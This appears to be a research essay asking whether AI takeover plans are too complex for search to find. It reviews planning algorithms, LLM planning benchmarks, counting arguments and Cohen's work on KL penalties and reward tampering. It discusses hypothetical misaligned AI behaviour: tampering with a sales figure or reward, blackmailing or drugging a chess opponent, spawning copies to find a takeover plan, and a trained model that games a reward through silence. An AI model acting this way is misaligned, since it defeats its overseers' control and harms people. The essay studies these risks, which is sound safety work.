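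Ngo thinks the argument clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem, and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he is willing to concede it for the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure each time, something else must explain why it works for some tasks and not others. That leaves open what would make curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks. People may need a lot of agency to cure cancer, in the sense of pursuing goals over long periods by whatever means work. But people are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why chess programs beat them so easily. Perhaps a system with less agency than a person could beat them at curing cancer too.

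One reply is that a task's safety depends mostly on its difficulty and its isolation from the outside world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but needs no contact with the outside world, so a safe system could probably do it. Founding a billion-dollar company is also hard, but it involves the real world at every step. Isolation is a good reason to think chess is safe, because a planner whose only actions are chess moves has no takeover plans in G. The role of difficulty is less clear. Ngo asks why the danger should begin at this level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

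Another commenter admits that nobody knows the threshold but suggests that building a billion-dollar company must lie above it if the company has to make its money from a real product in an established industry with plenty of competitors. Without that condition, an algorithm that is very good at trading shares might succeed without being dangerous. With it, the commenter thinks that only a dangerous algorithm could succeed, since a system that can work out how to outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general. Someone else points out that an easier way to reach a billion dollars is to found a modest software company and then cause hyperinflation.

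Several replies deny that even chess is safe. A sufficiently powerful optimizer whose only goal was to beat the grandmaster might gather computing power to check its moves, protect its servers against anyone who wanted to switch it off, and drug its opponent. Another commenter imagines an oracle that looks for the plan most likely to win and predicts that its user will play the moves badly. It tells the user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the user knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose. This plan is simpler than a game of good chess and might score slightly higher, so it counts against the premise that harmless plans score well enough, at least for a planner that always chooses a slightly better chance of winning.

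Ngo agrees that a highly intelligent and highly agentic system would do bad things when given the chess task, but replies that it would do so when given almost any task. He therefore considers this very little evidence about his question, which is how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task has to be. He compares this with watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world will already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. They hadn't, because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Ngo hopes that the first AI systems to do groundbreaking science will instead have a comparative disadvantage at taking over the world. He expects this reasoning to stop helping at some point, because a sufficiently general system could take over fairly easily even if that were what it did worst.

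This suggests a better version of the premise that dangerous plans are complex, which is that takeover is harder to plan than the task at hand for the particular system doing the planning. Takeover doesn't have to be complex by some universal measure. This version is plainly true for a chess program playing chess, but if the task is to take over the galaxy, it is plainly false for any system. Ngo leaves open whether solving alignment is harder than killing everyone. People survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and atmospheres, so there are many ways to kill everyone, and a commenter thinks this ought to make it easy. Having many fatal conditions does raise the number of plans that would succeed, but each plan still needs actions that bring one of those conditions about.

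### From most plans to the plan produced

Even if most successful plans for some hard goal are dangerous, whether a planner would produce a dangerous one depends on how closely its chance of picking each plan matches that plan's weight in the count.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this kind of reasoning to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible states of something in biology, such as the sequence of amino acids in a protein, and argue that so few would function that nothing could have found a working one at random. A protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. That number is correct, but evolution changes sequences that already work and keeps some of the results, rather than drawing whole sequences at random.

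Both sides of the dispute over complex plans can make the mistake of judging how likely an AI is to produce a kind of plan only by how common such plans are. Someone who argues that search will miss takeover plans because they are a tiny fraction of all plans is ignoring how search works. Chess programs find winning lines of play, which are also a tiny fraction of all legal games. Similarly, someone who argues that an AI's plan will be lethal because most successful plans are lethal needs a reason to think that the AI doesn't favour the exceptions. Image recognition shows how misleading such counts can be. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort a thousand new photographs into ten categories. If all of them were equally likely, a classifier would get about 10 percent of the photographs right, but well-trained classifiers do far better because training favours some ways of sorting over others.

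Bensinger weights plans by length rather than treating them all as equally likely, and he says in a footnote that random sampling isn't a particularly good approximation of machine learning. He argues that people are optimistic about plans because the plans they have experience with were weak or came from human brains, whereas AI systems lack the psychology all humans share and won't stay weak. He expects current methods to lead to something closer to a randomly sampled plan than to the plans of a civilisation of people like the mathematician John von Neumann.

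Quintin Pope, one of the post's critics, answers that one can describe any training process as random sampling under some weighting, so we can't infer from that description alone which plans will result. To reach Bensinger's conclusion, one would have to show what the actual weighting is and how it differs from that of human learning. Another commenter asks why it isn't enough that the weightings differ at all, since an arbitrary weighting unlike ours would be unlikely to lead to the same kinds of plans. Pope replies that people's learning biases also differ from one another without making their values completely alien, and that training on human data gives networks at least somewhat human-like biases.

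Pope's first point seems correct, and it applies equally to the complexity objection, which also needs the weights of a real generator. His second point is harder to assess. A commenter suggests asking a predictive AI how a person would do a task, because the plans people would use are a very different set from all the plans that would work. A reply in Bensinger's post is that a system needn't be human to predict humans, just as it needn't be a cloud to model clouds. Still, a generator that predicts people well will mostly propose what they would propose, at least for tasks people could do. For a task beyond anyone's ability, there is no human plan to predict. Predicting people could also produce dangerous plans, because human writing includes many plots to seize power.

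One can also count goals and ask what agents with randomly chosen goals would do. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He represents desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, and he assumes that Sia picks the act with the highest expected number. He then looks for acts that Sia is more likely to choose than she would be if all her options were equally likely. This test is weak, because with ten options, an act that she chooses 11 percent of the time would pass.

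Gallow finds only three biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, better cognitive abilities, new technology or gathering resources. If all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay her. He adds that something useful may still not be worth pursuing, given what she would have to give up and the chance of failure.

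These results don't refute Bensinger, who asks a different question. Sia may want anything, whereas Bensinger's random plan is known to achieve something extraordinarily hard, such as emulating a brain, and resources are far more useful for that than for fetching milk. But the results do weaken the inference from "useful for most goals" to "part of the plan that the agent picks". That inference requires knowing what else the agent could do and the drawbacks of each option. The complexity objection's appeal to simpler harmless plans requires the same knowledge.

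Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, draws on Gallow to criticise mathematical arguments that AI agents would seek power. In one of them, Alexander Turner and colleagues prove that rearranging any desirable reward function, the rule that rewards an agent for its results, yields many undesirable ones. Thorstad objects that this proof relies on almost no assumptions about the people who design the system. Designers don't pick a reward function blindly, so he thinks we should ask what will happen given the choices they are likely to make. He accepts that choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but says that this claim needs its own argument.

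Bensinger does offer an argument, which is about training. Developers can't let a system kill people to train it not to, so they have to rely on flawed substitutes, and the system's behaviour in training may not carry over to the hard tasks they eventually give it. This argument would be just as strong if harmless plans vastly outnumbered lethal ones.

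## How search reaches long plans

The premise that search rarely produces complex plans is most convincing for a planner that searches blindly. If it has b options at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences of actions, so 10 options at each of 40 steps give 10⁴⁰ sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to check them all, some 20 trillion times the age of the universe. Faster hardware barely helps, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten. A computer a million times faster could search only six steps deeper in the same time.

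Shah's takeover plan would surely need far more than forty steps if typing one command counts as a step. But a planner that searched this way couldn't write an ordinary program either, and planners have at least three ways to avoid so much computation.

### Making a rough plan first

A planner can find a rough plan that ignores the details, then fill in the gaps between its steps. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. The planner first plans the robot's route through the rooms as if every door were open, then adds the steps for opening doors.

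Suppose the 40-step plan has two main stages, each main stage splits into four short ones, each short stage takes five actions, and there are ten options per step at every level of detail. Finding the two main stages takes at most 10² = 100 tries, splitting them takes at most 2 × 10⁴ = 20,000, and filling in the eight short stages takes at most 8 × 10⁵ = 800,000. The total is at most 820,100 tries, compared with 10⁴⁰ for blind search. Doubling the plan to 80 steps and adding one more level roughly doubles the work, whereas blind search would go from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁸⁰ tries. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) credits Korf and Knoblock with the general result that abstraction can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

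Macros, the stored routines that a planner treats as single actions, can have a similar effect. If five macros of five actions each were enough to build the whole plan, the planner would have 15 options at each of eight steps, which gives about 2.6 billion sequences. Bäckström and colleagues note that macros sometimes shrink the search space exponentially.

All this depends on the subplans not interfering with each other. Knoblock's version of the condition is that filling in the details must not change anything the rough plan has already achieved. Treating the robot's doors as details meets this condition if the goal is only about boxes. If the goal also includes leaving a particular door shut, that door is no longer a detail, because the robot may need a route to it. Even when the condition is met, it may be impossible to fill in the details. An earlier paper, *A theory of abstraction for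 hierarchical planning*, acknowledges that the assumptions behind the linear result would be hard to guarantee in general.

Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* analyzes the case where the assumptions fail. If r stages of k actions each interact, the planner has to solve them together, which takes about b^(rk) tries. Two interacting stages in the example would take 10¹⁰ tries instead of 200,000, and if all eight interacted, the search would again take 10⁴⁰.

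Rough plans that look fine but can't be completed also slow the search. Suppose each rough plan has ten possible refinements at the next level, and each plan has an even chance of being refinable. In Bacchus and Yang's model, dead ends then multiply the work by something like (0.5 × 10)² = 25 with three levels of detail, and by 5⁹, about two million, with ten. In experiments with two planning programs, Abstrips and AbTweak, planning with abstraction was sometimes slower than planning without it. Bacchus and Yang find that abstraction usually helps if bad rough plans fail at an early level, before the planner has put much work into them.

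Takeover seems a poor fit for this method. Its stages probably interact, because if somebody notices a theft of computing power, every later stage becomes harder. Shah's outline also puts what is probably the hardest step late. But the stages of founding a company interact too, so these difficulties aren't limited to dangerous plans.

### Guidance from training

A trained generator assigns some actions higher probability than others. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) uses this in a method called Levin tree search. The search keeps a list of partial plans. At each step, called a node expansion, it takes the partial plan with the lowest ratio of length to generator probability and adds the actions that could come next. The ratio includes length because a search guided by probability alone could follow an endless chain of likely actions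 and never try anything else.

Orseau and colleagues prove that the search reaches a plan of length d and generator probability p within d/p expansions. Until it reaches the plan, the search only expands partial plans whose length is at most d/p times their probability. The probabilities of the separate branches add up to at most 1, so the branches' lengths add up to at most d/p, which limits the number of expansions to d/p.

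If the generator gives each right step a probability of 0.9, a 40-step plan has p = 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, and the bound is about 2,700. Other cases vary enormously:

| Steps | Probability of each right step | p | Bound d/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 billion |
| 40 | 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 44 trillion |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.015 | 2,700 |
| 40 | 0.99, except one step at one in a billion | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 59 billion |
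| 400 | 0.99 | 0.018 | 22,000 |
| 400 | 0.9 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 × 10²⁰ |

A plan of 400 familiar steps can therefore take much less computation to find than a plan of ten unfamiliar ones. The last row shows that search still grows exponentially with guidance, but more slowly. When the right step has a probability of 0.9, each step multiplies the search by about 1.1 instead of 10, though over a long enough plan even 1.1 adds up to a lot of computation. A better search algorithm can't avoid this in general. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) reports that for any generator there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of d/p expansions in the worst case.

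Orseau and colleagues tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. They trained a neural network to suggest moves and then ran the search on 1,000 computer-generated levels. It solved them all, in 40 moves on average and 106 at most. The same search solved 88 levels when every move was treated as equally likely and each level had a limit of 100,000 expansions. LAMA, a conventional planner with no trained network, also solved all 1,000, so good guidance can come from sources other than training.

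Two of the levels took more than half of the 6.6 million expansions, probably because the network had learned only from the easier levels, which it could solve without search, and so gave poor guidance on the hardest ones. Mixing 1 percent random choice into the network's suggestions cut the total to 5 million.

The bound applies to finding one particular plan. When many plans would work, drawing whole plans at random from the generator can be far quicker. For example, if a plan consists of 40 two-way choices, all equally likely, and half of the complete sequences succeed, Levin tree search would expand about a trillion partial plans before finishing any sequence, while random draws would find a successful plan in two tries on average.

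Planners can also combine guidance with subgoals. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives an example in which a planner faces 100 two-way choices, with 1,000 marked points halfway along, only one of which leads to the goal. Finding the marked points and then searching onward from each takes about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ expansions at worst. Searching without them could take about 2¹⁰⁰, more than 500 billion times as many. So subgoals can help a lot even if 999 in 1,000 are misleading, as long as the planner can recognise them. A takeover has some recognisable halfway points, such as control of a lot of money, but reaching one doesn't show much about whether the rest of the plan would work.

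### Planning again along the way

The third way to avoid searching through every full-length plan is to never make a complete plan. Suppose the planner has ten options at each step. It looks five steps ahead, takes one action, observes the result and plans again. Over 40 steps it examines 40 × 10⁵ = 4 million sequences. The early steps still have to suit the later ones. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner stays there. An earlier Sokoban solver, which Orseau and colleagues use for comparison, committed to a move after every 500 expansions and solved 87 percent of its levels.

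Language models may already work somewhat like this. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether models' internal states, just before the models began to reason in writing, predicted how many steps the reasoning would take. They predicted it poorly on all but two tasks, and in those two the number of steps follows the length of the question, which the model can observe. This is only indirect evidence, because a system could have a sound overall strategy without knowing how many steps it will take.

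Replanning is a problem for the complexity objection. A planner might start by acquiring money and computing power for some other purpose, and only later come across a way to take control. G would contain no takeover plan on the first day. Whether such a planner ends up taking control depends on how likely each step is given what the earlier steps have made possible, and that probability could rise a lot along the way.

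### Finding a plan and proving it the best

How long a search takes also depends on whether it only has to find a good plan or must prove that no other plan is better. In *Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects of Ill-behaved Evaluation Functions*, Cushing, Benton and colleagues (2017) imagine a problem whose best plan has 10 actions and whose second-best has 1,000. Finding the 10-action plan should take time exponential in 10 at most. Proving that the 1,000-action plan isn't better takes time exponential in at least 1,000, because in general the only way is to find the longer plan. With ten options per step, that is 10¹⁰ sequences compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

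A*, a standard search algorithm, always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost, and it stops when no lower-cost plan can remain. This can make even a short plan hard to find. Cushing and colleagues give the example of a counter that wraps around. A 20-bit version runs from 0 to 1,048,575 and then returns to 0. It starts at 0, and the goal is to reach 1,048,574, which takes either two steps down or 1,048,574 steps up. Every step has a cost of 1 except the step between 0 and 1,048,575, which has a cost of 524,288. The two-step plan therefore has about half the total cost of the long one. But a search that follows the lowest cost so far counts up through half a million numbers before it tries the high-cost step down, while a search that goes by the number of steps finds the short plan almost immediately.

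This distinction gives the complexity objection some support. The highest-scoring of all possible plans may be a takeover, but a planner that has found a decent short plan can't check every plan of 1,000 actions. By the same reasoning, a planner could find a short dangerous plan without first ruling out any long harmless ones.

### How well language models plan

The premise should therefore be about how likely the generator is to propose a plan, not how many steps the plan has. Search rarely produces plans that the generator is very unlikely to propose, even with all the subgoals, tries and replanning available to the planner. Language models are good for testing this because researchers have long given them classical planning problems, in which a formal description lists every object, every action and the goal.

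*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) cites early evaluations that covered models from GPT-3 to OpenAI's first reasoning models and concluded that even the later ones could not plan reliably. The paper also presents evidence that a model needs two separate abilities to plan. It must know which actions are possible now and what they would change, and it must know which situations it can still reach.

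Newer models do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models worked without tools, and a validation program checked every plan. For comparison, three conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, so that the meanings of words like "drive" and "truck" could no longer serve as clues. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner.

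| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (conventional planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

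Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in a domain about lifts. If GPT-5 got each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would produce such a plan about once in 35 million tries. So either its accuracy per step was much higher or, more probably, it was following a simple routine. The models did best in domains with repetitive patterns. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, while the conventional planners solved between 15 and 38. In Sokoban, it solved only 15 of 45, while the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. When stacking blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch, which makes the plan longer but each step easier to get right.

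Length still matters when a model has to write out every move. *SokoBench* (2026) tests models on puzzles set in corridors of increasing length. Accuracy is high for short corridors but drops quickly as they lengthen, and beyond a certain length the models fail completely. They fail mainly because they get stuck repeating the same action or line of reasoning until they run out of tokens. A longer corridor isn't much harder to describe, so the failures come from the model's trouble generating long plans rather than from any deeper complexity in the plans.

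Changing how the planner generates plans can remove much of the difficulty. In *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes short Python programs, each meant to solve every problem in a domain. A validator checks the programs' plans. The method keeps the programs with the shortest valid plans and shows them to the model when it writes the next batch. The final programs averaged 0.91 for plan quality, against 0.93 for the best conventional planners and 0.64 for programs that a model wrote through step-by-step prompting. The model was GPT-4o, which was already old, and the cost was $1.82 per domain. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports a similar gain. Its pipeline, which uses formal planning descriptions, raised GPT-5-mini's average success from 76.6 to 91.6 percent on a set of older planning tests, but Gemini 3 Flash scored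 about 97 percent with or without it.

Even letting a model reason before it answers makes a large difference. On *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a benchmark of planning under constraints in Bangla, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 gave the exact right answer 30.9 percent of the time when it answered directly and 80.3 percent when it reasoned first, with the same weights. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 98.7 percent. Planning accuracy still falls as the benchmark's problems get harder.

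### What would make a takeover plan likely

No published study seems to have measured how often a language model would propose a workable takeover plan while pursuing some other goal. At least four factors should affect that rate, and the planning benchmarks give evidence about some of them.

Human writing is the most obvious guide for a model's search. Models score lower when names are scrambled, which suggests that they find a plan more easily when the subject is familiar, and takeover by machines is a very familiar subject. Novels and forum posts have made models likely to produce the outline of such a plan. But nobody has carried one out, so there is no record of a detailed version that worked. Much has been written about the parts, including fraud, hacking, coups and the running of large companies.

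Familiarity also seems to matter less for stronger models. Scrambling reduced the number of tasks solved by 41 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and by 6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often recognised the underlying puzzle from its structure, but only in four of the eight domains. With scrambling, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition can't explain much of its success.

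Missing knowledge could be a bigger obstacle. The benchmarks list every action and its effects, whereas a takeover would depend on things the system doesn't know, such as an undiscovered security flaw. If a fixed plan has to contain a particular random 12-character password, even a very capable generator has at most about a one in 5 × 10²³ chance of getting it right. The chance can be much higher if the plan instead includes a step for finding the password, because the system can look for it and then replan. So missing knowledge only makes a takeover plan improbable if the system has no good way of acquiring it.

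New ideas are hard to find for a similar reason. If every step of a 40-step plan has probability 0.99, the bound is about 60. If one of those steps instead has probability one in a billion, the bound rises to about 59 billion. If taking control needs a step that nobody has thought of, the familiar steps around it won't help the generator find it. But it isn't clear that takeover needs a new idea, since a planner may get there by combining known steps.

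Developers also train models to avoid harmful plans, which lowers the probability of steps that look harmful. Orseau and colleagues point out that if a generator wrongly gives a sequence a probability too close to zero, the search may never find it. They treat this as a defect, but developers want it to happen to a takeover plan. However, a useful assistant has to be able to propose ordinary steps such as renting servers and opening accounts, so training can only suppress the few steps that give the plan away. Adding some random choice also sets a minimum probability. If 1 percent of the probability is spread evenly over Sokoban's four moves, each move has at least a one in 400 chance. For a language model with 100,000 possible tokens, the same 1 percent would give a minimum of one in ten million per token, so a suppressed step several tokens long would still be extremely unlikely.

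## Short plans with high objective scores

An unknown password or an undiscovered idea makes a plan hard to find only if the plan has to contain it. According to the short-plan reply, some dangerous plans are short, score highly, and contain no such information. If so, they would undermine the premise that dangerous plans are complex.

At least three kinds of plan might be both short and high-scoring. A planner could interfere with the measurement that sets its score. It could start or instruct another capable optimizer, a system that searches for ways to do well by some measure. Or it could gather general-purpose resources, such as money and computing power, before deciding how to use them.

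Suppose an online furniture shop gives a planner access to its computers and tells it to maximize the daily sales figure shown on a screen in the office. The planner can place adverts, set prices, and write to the database that feeds the screen.

### What is short about them

The planner could raise the figure by changing the number in the database with one command of about 40 characters. A generator trained on ordinary code would easily propose such commands, and the plan leaves almost nothing to work out later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses plans of this kind, in which a system alters the program that computes its reward, and compares them to a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. People can easily see how such tricks would raise the reward, so an advanced system presumably could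 too. But a wrong number hurts only the shop. The plan would become catastrophic only if the planner also had a reason and the means to stop people from ever correcting the number.

A plan to delegate is just as short. The planner could start a more capable system and tell it to keep the figure as high as possible, which takes one action and one sentence and leaves all the difficult work to that system. The plan would be catastrophic if the system could take control and found that doing so was the best way to follow its instruction. The shortest instruction is also the most dangerous, because adding limits on what the system may do would lengthen it.

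Delegation can make a planner more likely to produce a rare takeover plan without making the plan any simpler. The delegate still has to find the plan, and if it is no better than the planner and makes no more attempts, it seems just as likely to miss it. But delegation can also increase the number of attempts. Suppose a planner has a one in a million chance of finding a workable takeover plan in a day. If it starts 10,000 copies of itself and runs them for 100 days, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent, provided their attempts are independent. The complexity objection therefore has to hold for every optimizer the planner can reach, and for all the computing power it can give them.

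The planner might also have reason not to delegate, since a delegate with other goals could leave the sales figure at zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that such an agent has to make sure any intelligent subsystems it starts are weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals.

The third candidate is "get as much money and computing power as possible, then plan again". This leaves nearly everything for later and isn't dangerous in itself, since companies do it all the time. It leads to catastrophe only if the planner later uses these resources to take control, or if it never stops gathering them and nobody can make it stop. It is therefore a short first step rather than a short dangerous plan, though the distinction matters less if the planner is likely to continue.

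Like Shah's outline, these plans score highly only if the planner's world model W predicts that they will work. A planner that has only ever changed prices may have no grounds for predicting that a million dollars, or a clever delegate, will eventually raise the sales figure.

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* describes a case where the prediction would probably be missing. A goal-directed program runs inside a larger system that predicts text, and its actions have only ever affected the computation around it. One possible model of its situation covers only that computation. In another, its actions affect a computer on Earth. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, but the second needs an extra part to connect the program's actions to the outside world. The program would therefore probably use the simpler model and have no reason to look for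 ways out of the computation. The shop's planner differs because its adverts and prices already affect the outside world.

### A penalty for doing what people wouldn't

A generator that imitates people will mostly propose what people would do, so it is unlikely to propose taking over the world to sell furniture. Developers use this idea as a safeguard in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn more reward. They start from a base model that predicts human behaviour and penalize the trained system for departing from it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) say in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the developers of all the leading language models at the time did this. Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty can be small even for behaviour that no person would ever show, if that behaviour is simple.

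The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(a) is the probability that the trained system takes action a, and β(a) is the probability under the base model, then

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

summed over all the actions. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. We can think of it as the amount of evidence an observer would expect to get, by watching the trained system, that it isn't the base model. If the base model does something once in a thousand times and the trained system always does it, the penalty is about 10 bits. If the base model never does it, the penalty is infinite.

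This offers limited reassurance because the base model only approximates people. Suppose people never press a certain button, but a predictor, allowing for uncertainty, gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. A system that presses the button with that probability has zero penalty relative to the predictor, even though its penalty relative to the people themselves would be infinite.

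A penalty can also be small because the behaviour quickly becomes predictable. Suppose the base model leaves one reply in a thousand blank, but after one blank reply, the next has a 99 percent chance of being blank too. A system that sends 50 blank replies in a row then incurs a penalty of about 10 bits for the first and 0.7 bits for the other 49 combined. If every blank reply were as unlikely as the first, the total would be about 500 bits.

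Cohen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to plans that earn nearly the highest possible reward. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might have produced the human behaviour it has observed. Before seeing any data, the imitator gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight.

Take any program that predicts people well, and let E be an event that has never happened. One can write a second program that behaves exactly like the first until E happens, and from then on searches for actions that earn a high reward and takes them. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data favours one over the other. The second is longer by at most

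Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

K is description length, and U is the very short rule that adds up rewards. The target v can be any score below the best achievable, and ξ is the probability that the imitator assigns to everything that has happened so far. The search uses the product of v and ξ as its threshold. The constant d covers the code for the search and a few other routines.

The imitator therefore assigns at least about 2^−Δ of its total weight to programs that switch in this way. A trained system that makes the same switch after E incurs a penalty of at most about Δ bits, once in its lifetime. More training data would help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with the simplest one of your second month of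 life.

Suppose the switch takes Δ = 2,000 bits. A penalty averaging 0.001 bits per token would be almost invisible in any one conversation, but over ten million tokens it adds up to 10,000 bits, five times Δ.

This shows that dangerous plans are simple only in the sense in which brute-force search gives perfect chess a short description. The short program contains an instruction to search for whatever scores above v, not a takeover plan. When they apply the theorem, Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent is clever enough to recognise unsafe strategies, and that only unsafe strategies earn nearly the maximum reward permanently. So the theorem shows that a KL penalty may not restrain a planner that can already find a dangerous plan, but it doesn't show that a limited planner would find one.

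It also doesn't imply that an imitator would start behaving this way by itself. If Δ is 100 bits, the switching programs may have only about one part in 10³⁰ of the imitator's weight, and sampling from the imitator would practically never produce the switch. Cohen and Hutter reject the argument that imitators are dangerous because "accomplish X optimally" is simpler than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and a model that acts like a human in most situations and optimally in a few special ones would be cumbersome. Even very thorough human work does not resemble taking over the world to make sure of the result. The danger arises when a second process searches the imitator's unlikely behaviours for the ones with high scores.

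### Silence in the classroom

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument using Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the base model. The trained system played a teacher in a written conversation, and plain Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each transcript ended after 256 tokens.

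The researchers gave each teacher a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because they had difficulty tuning a fixed penalty per token. Ten nats are enough for a teacher to settle on behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats are enough for behaviour it would show about once in 485 million. The researchers trained seven teachers and discarded one that had learned poorly.

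The teachers with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating model gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. These teachers also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. They used much of their budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. The teachers with 10 nats did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral the better teacher in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat teachers and 85 percent with the 10-nat teachers.

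Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, Mixtral overestimated the probability of silence, and training exploited the error. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total budget fixed didn't make silence rarer, and it made silence more frequent for the 20-nat teachers. This supports the advice to consider the total penalty rather than the penalty per token.

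The experiment does not test the claim that matters most for dangerous plans, which is that behaviour is simple *because* it earns nearly the highest reward. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it would have been simple even if it had earned a low reward. The result is also some evidence for the complexity objection, because the short, high-scoring behaviour that training found was a harmless cheat.

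Cohen and colleagues suggest a different base model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible accounts of how people behave. If the accounts disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. With high probability, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on how people actually behave. They sum this up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model efficiently, and a system that followed it might not be able to do much that people can't.

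### Agents that control their own reward

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent's best plan would be harmful. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains it with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box and sends the number to an agent, which has to learn what makes the number go up. The agent could hypothesize that reward depends on how good the world is, or that it depends on what the camera sees. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nobody interferes with the box or the camera, and no observation can refute the second.

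In the furniture shop example, reward might depend on sales or on the number on the screen. An agent could test these hypotheses by changing the number for one minute. If the reward changes with it, the agent doesn't need to sell furniture to get reward.

Cohen lists the assumptions behind the argument in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The argument concerns AI capable enough to take over the world. He doesn't expect merely human-level AI to threaten humanity except by helping to build something more advanced.

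1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. Some critics object that trained agents won't be trying to maximize reward, so they won't ask where it comes from. Cohen replies with an agent that keeps facing new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward and then do that, and he thinks it would find the same strategy useful elsewhere. This is persuasive for agents that learn from reward as they work. It is less so for a system that receives no reward after its training ends.
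2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Agents that are pessimistic about untested actions may not, and neither may agents that have to stay close to human behaviour. Cohen thinks that some developers might avoid this assumption by accident, since they already use KL penalties for other reasons.
3. The agent has no strong bias against the hypothesis about the physical source of its reward. A program that has only ever seen chessboards probably does have one, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a story about a computer on Earth with a memory cell that records wins. Cohen expects the bias to be weaker in agents that do economic work, which have to model the outside world anyway.
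4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little. For an agent that cares only about the next few minutes, even a short experiment may cost too much. An agent that has stopped learning can't run a useful one.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. Cohen has designed an exception, which seals the agent and a human operator in a room and ends the task if anything threatens the seal. He doesn't expect many developers to go to the trouble unless a law requires it.
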